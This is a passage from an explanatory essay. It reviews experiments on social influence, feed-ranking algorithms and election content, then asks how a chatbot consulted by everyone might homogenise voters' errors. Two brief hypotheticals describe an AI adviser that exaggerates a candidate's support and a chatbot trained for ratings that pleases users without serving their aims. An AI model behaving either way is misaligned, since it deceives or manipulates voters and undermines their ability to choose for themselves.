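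In the first experiment, songs appeared in random order. In the second, people who saw the download counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top, as they might in a feed, and the songs' success became even more unequal and less predictable. This comparison is less reliable than comparisons within each experiment, because the participants probably came from different parts of the recruiting website. In the first experiment, 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second.

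*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which 12,207 participants saw false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. If voters reacted the same way, an adviser that exaggerated a candidate's support could create some of the support it reported.

Song downloads don't measure whether people chose well, because no song is the correct choice. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, used questions with known answers, such as the population density of Switzerland and the number of murders there in 2006. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate estimates. Each student estimated each answer five times in a row. Between estimates, the students saw nothing for some questions,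 the group's average for others, and everyone's individual estimates for the rest.

When the students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this makes a group less useful as a source of advice. A government that received twelve similar estimates might feel sure of the answer even if the true value lay outside their range.

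The averages that some students saw could be very misleading. A few enormous guesses raised the average first estimate of population density to 2,644 people per square kilometer, when the true value was 184. Yet the groups that saw averages became slightly more accurate, because typical estimates were too low and the inflated averages raised them.

An identity called the diversity prediction theorem helps interpret the result. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. In the earlier example of residents guessing the number of bus passengers, the residents' average squared error and the variance were both 4 million at first, so the group's error was zero. After the chatbot's advice, the average squared error fell to 1.56 million, but the variance fell further, to 1 million, so the group's squared error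 rose to 0.56 million.

Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, applies the theorem to the Zurich students. If their estimates became less varied while the group's error stayed the same, they must have become more accurate as individuals. A reanalysis of the data confirmed this, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified.

### When one person is at the center

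Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then tested whether influence can also improve a group's combined estimate. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a pictured plate of food. In 13 networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of contacts, saw the average of those contacts' estimates, and revised their own estimate twice. In 13 other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest. Eight control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

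In the networks of equals, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The control groups' averages did not improve significantly. The networks' averages probably improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less, which gave them more influence over the final average.

For example, suppose the new bus lines will carry 6,000 passengers. One resident guesses 6,200 and a neighbor guesses 9,000. The resident then moves a tenth of the way toward the neighbor's guess, and the neighbor moves halfway toward the resident's. Their guesses become 6,480 and 7,600, and their average improves from 7,600 to 7,040.

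Networks with a central person did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. *Penn Study* (Lerner, 2017) quotes Centola as saying that opinion leaders were more likely to lead groups astray than to improve them. But Becker reports no significant change in either direction across all the trials with a central person.

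A chatbot that everyone consults is in the same position as the central people in this experiment. It may be a better adviser than they were, since the researchers chose them at random. But those people could revise their estimates after seeing other people's, whereas a chatbot may give the same answer whatever its current users know. Suppose the residents' average guess is 6,000, the chatbot says 7,500, and everyone moves 40% of the way toward it each time they ask. Their average rises to 6,600, then 6,960, then 7,176. With enough repetition, it approaches 7,500 whatever they first guessed, and the group becomes as wrong as the chatbot. If the residents instead exchanged estimates with one another and gave everyone's equal weight, their average would stay at 6,000.

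Later work has not settled when influence helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the findings as conflicting and argues that the effect depends on people's first estimates. Becker also notes that the effect of influence on yes-or-no beliefs is largely unexplored, so influence that improves average estimates may not improve majority votes.

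### Changing people's feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content these users saw and made them less active, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

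This does not prove that ranking has no political effect, because switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off on X, without the company's cooperation. They paid active American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study after about seven weeks. About three quarters had used the ranked feed before the study, and the rest had used the chronological one. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who had started with the same feed and kept it.

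| Outcome | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change significantly in either direction.

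The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17% versus 15%) and fewer posts from news organizations (11% versus 27%). People who switched ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing if those people later returned to a chronological feed. Switching ranking off therefore shows how people's views change once it stops, but not what they would have thought if they had never used it.

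The raw figures fit this explanation. At the end, 41% of the people who had switched ranking on did not have a positive view of Zelensky. The share was also 41% among those who had used ranking all along, and 33% among those who kept the chronological feed.

However, people have to choose the chronological feed, and those who do may react differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues checked that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the results, but could not rule out personality as an explanation. The effects also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The study measured opinions, not votes, and does not show whether the new opinions were better informed.

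In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. It lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and inserted more of them for others, which raised exposure by 23%.

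People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Changing the feed also affected anger and sadness while people were using it, but not in the survey afterward.

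Reducing these posts had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If larger studies confirm this, platforms could show less hostile content with little loss of engagement. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not attract more than moderate ones did.

A co-author, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that the extension did not remove any posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Whether someone would welcome the reordering might depend on whether they want to think better of political opponents or see their worst statements. The study measured feelings and behavior, so it does not show whether people would have endorsed the new order.

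Both experiments on X compared randomly assigned groups, so differences between the groups can be attributed to the feed. An audit of the 2025 Romanian presidential election measured only what the platforms showed. Romania's Constitutional Court had annulled the 2024 election, partly because algorithms had given one candidate disproportionate exposure. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes the audit. EDRi's Romanian member group, ApTI, created four new accounts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and collected thousands of posts during the campaign. Three were set up as adults' accounts that followed only the candidates' official accounts, and one as a minor's account that followed educational and gaming content.

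The adult accounts saw about as much political content from personal accounts they did not follow as from the candidates. Political content did not decrease during the legal silence period before the vote, when campaigning is banned. In that period, 80% of the posts in the minor's TikTok feed were political. The audit used only four accounts, which never liked or shared anything, so it may not represent what ordinary users saw. It also cannot show how anyone voted. The experiment in *Science* measured feelings toward the other party, not votes, though EDRi also cites it as evidence that algorithms directly shape election results.

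### Individual and collective diversity

A recommender can widen each person's choices while making everyone's choices more alike. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) gives the example of a system that recommends the same five very different items to everyone. Each person's list is varied, but the whole population sees only five items.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization* (2024) measures two kinds of diversity separately. Diversity within users is the average variance of what each person consumes, and diversity between users is the variance of their individual averages. Suppose the tenants in a town read only about buses (scored 0) and an equal number of shopkeepers read only about trade (scored 1). Diversity within users is 0 and diversity between users is 0.25. If a recommender leads everyone to read equally about both, diversity within users rises to 0.25 and diversity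 between users falls to 0. Everyone now reads about the other group's concerns, but if they all read the same articles, few people know anything their neighbors don't.

In simulations, recommenders often widen individual exploration while reducing collective diversity. All but one of the recommenders in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) did this, and one reduced collective diversity by 28%. The exception was the most accurate recommender, which widened individual exploration the most. It reduced collective diversity at first, but the loss almost disappeared when users relied on it fully.

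*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated the same loop with data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a single product gets nearly all the sales. As users relied more on recommendations, concentration generally rose on the Amazon data, in one case from 0.71 to 0.95, but changed little on the Last.fm data. The three recommenders that raised concentration most on the Amazon data also widened individual choices the least, so greater variety for each person does not have to reduce collective variety.

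Studies of real users also show mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which collaborative filtering (recommending what similar customers bought) made each customer's purchases more varied but overall sales less varied. In another, personalized recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts but from a narrower range.

For elections, variety in what people read matters mainly because it affects whether they make the same mistakes. If everyone in town read the same accurate summary of the bus measure, their reading would be less varied, but they might well vote better.

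### From feeds to chatbots

A recommender selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers and can respond to a user's objections. Feed experiments may therefore underestimate how much a persuasive chatbot could influence someone in a single conversation. They could also overestimate the influence of an ordinary chatbot. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day, mostly without asking for political content, while a voter may consult a chatbot only once and can ask it for the other side's case.

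Chatbots, like feeds, can learn from the wrong signal. If a company trained its chatbot to get high ratings or long conversations, the chatbot would learn from users' reactions, as a feed does. People could enjoy using it without getting help to vote in line with their own aims.

Chatbots, like recommender systems, may have effects that last after people stop using them. Someone who forms an opinion of a candidate with a chatbot's help, for example, may keep that opinion after giving up the chatbot. A study that only took chatbots away from people could therefore find no effect, as the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram did, even if the chatbots had already changed people's views. Researchers would also need to study people who are starting to use chatbots.

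Few of these experiments show whether people's choices improved. No song is the correct choice, and judging warmth toward a party or an opinion of Zelensky as right or wrong requires a further standard. The Zurich students and the participants in Becker's study answered questions that had correct answers, but they were estimating numbers rather than voting.

The feed experiments also assigned individuals to different conditions, so they cannot show how often a whole electorate would reach a different result. The music experiment could measure this variation because it ran eight worlds side by side. Researchers could test AI advice similarly by creating many separate groups, giving some a shared chatbot, and having every group vote on factual questions about policies. If people in the chatbot groups were right more often individually but their majorities were right less often, that would be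 the loss the jury theorem predicts for a shared adviser.
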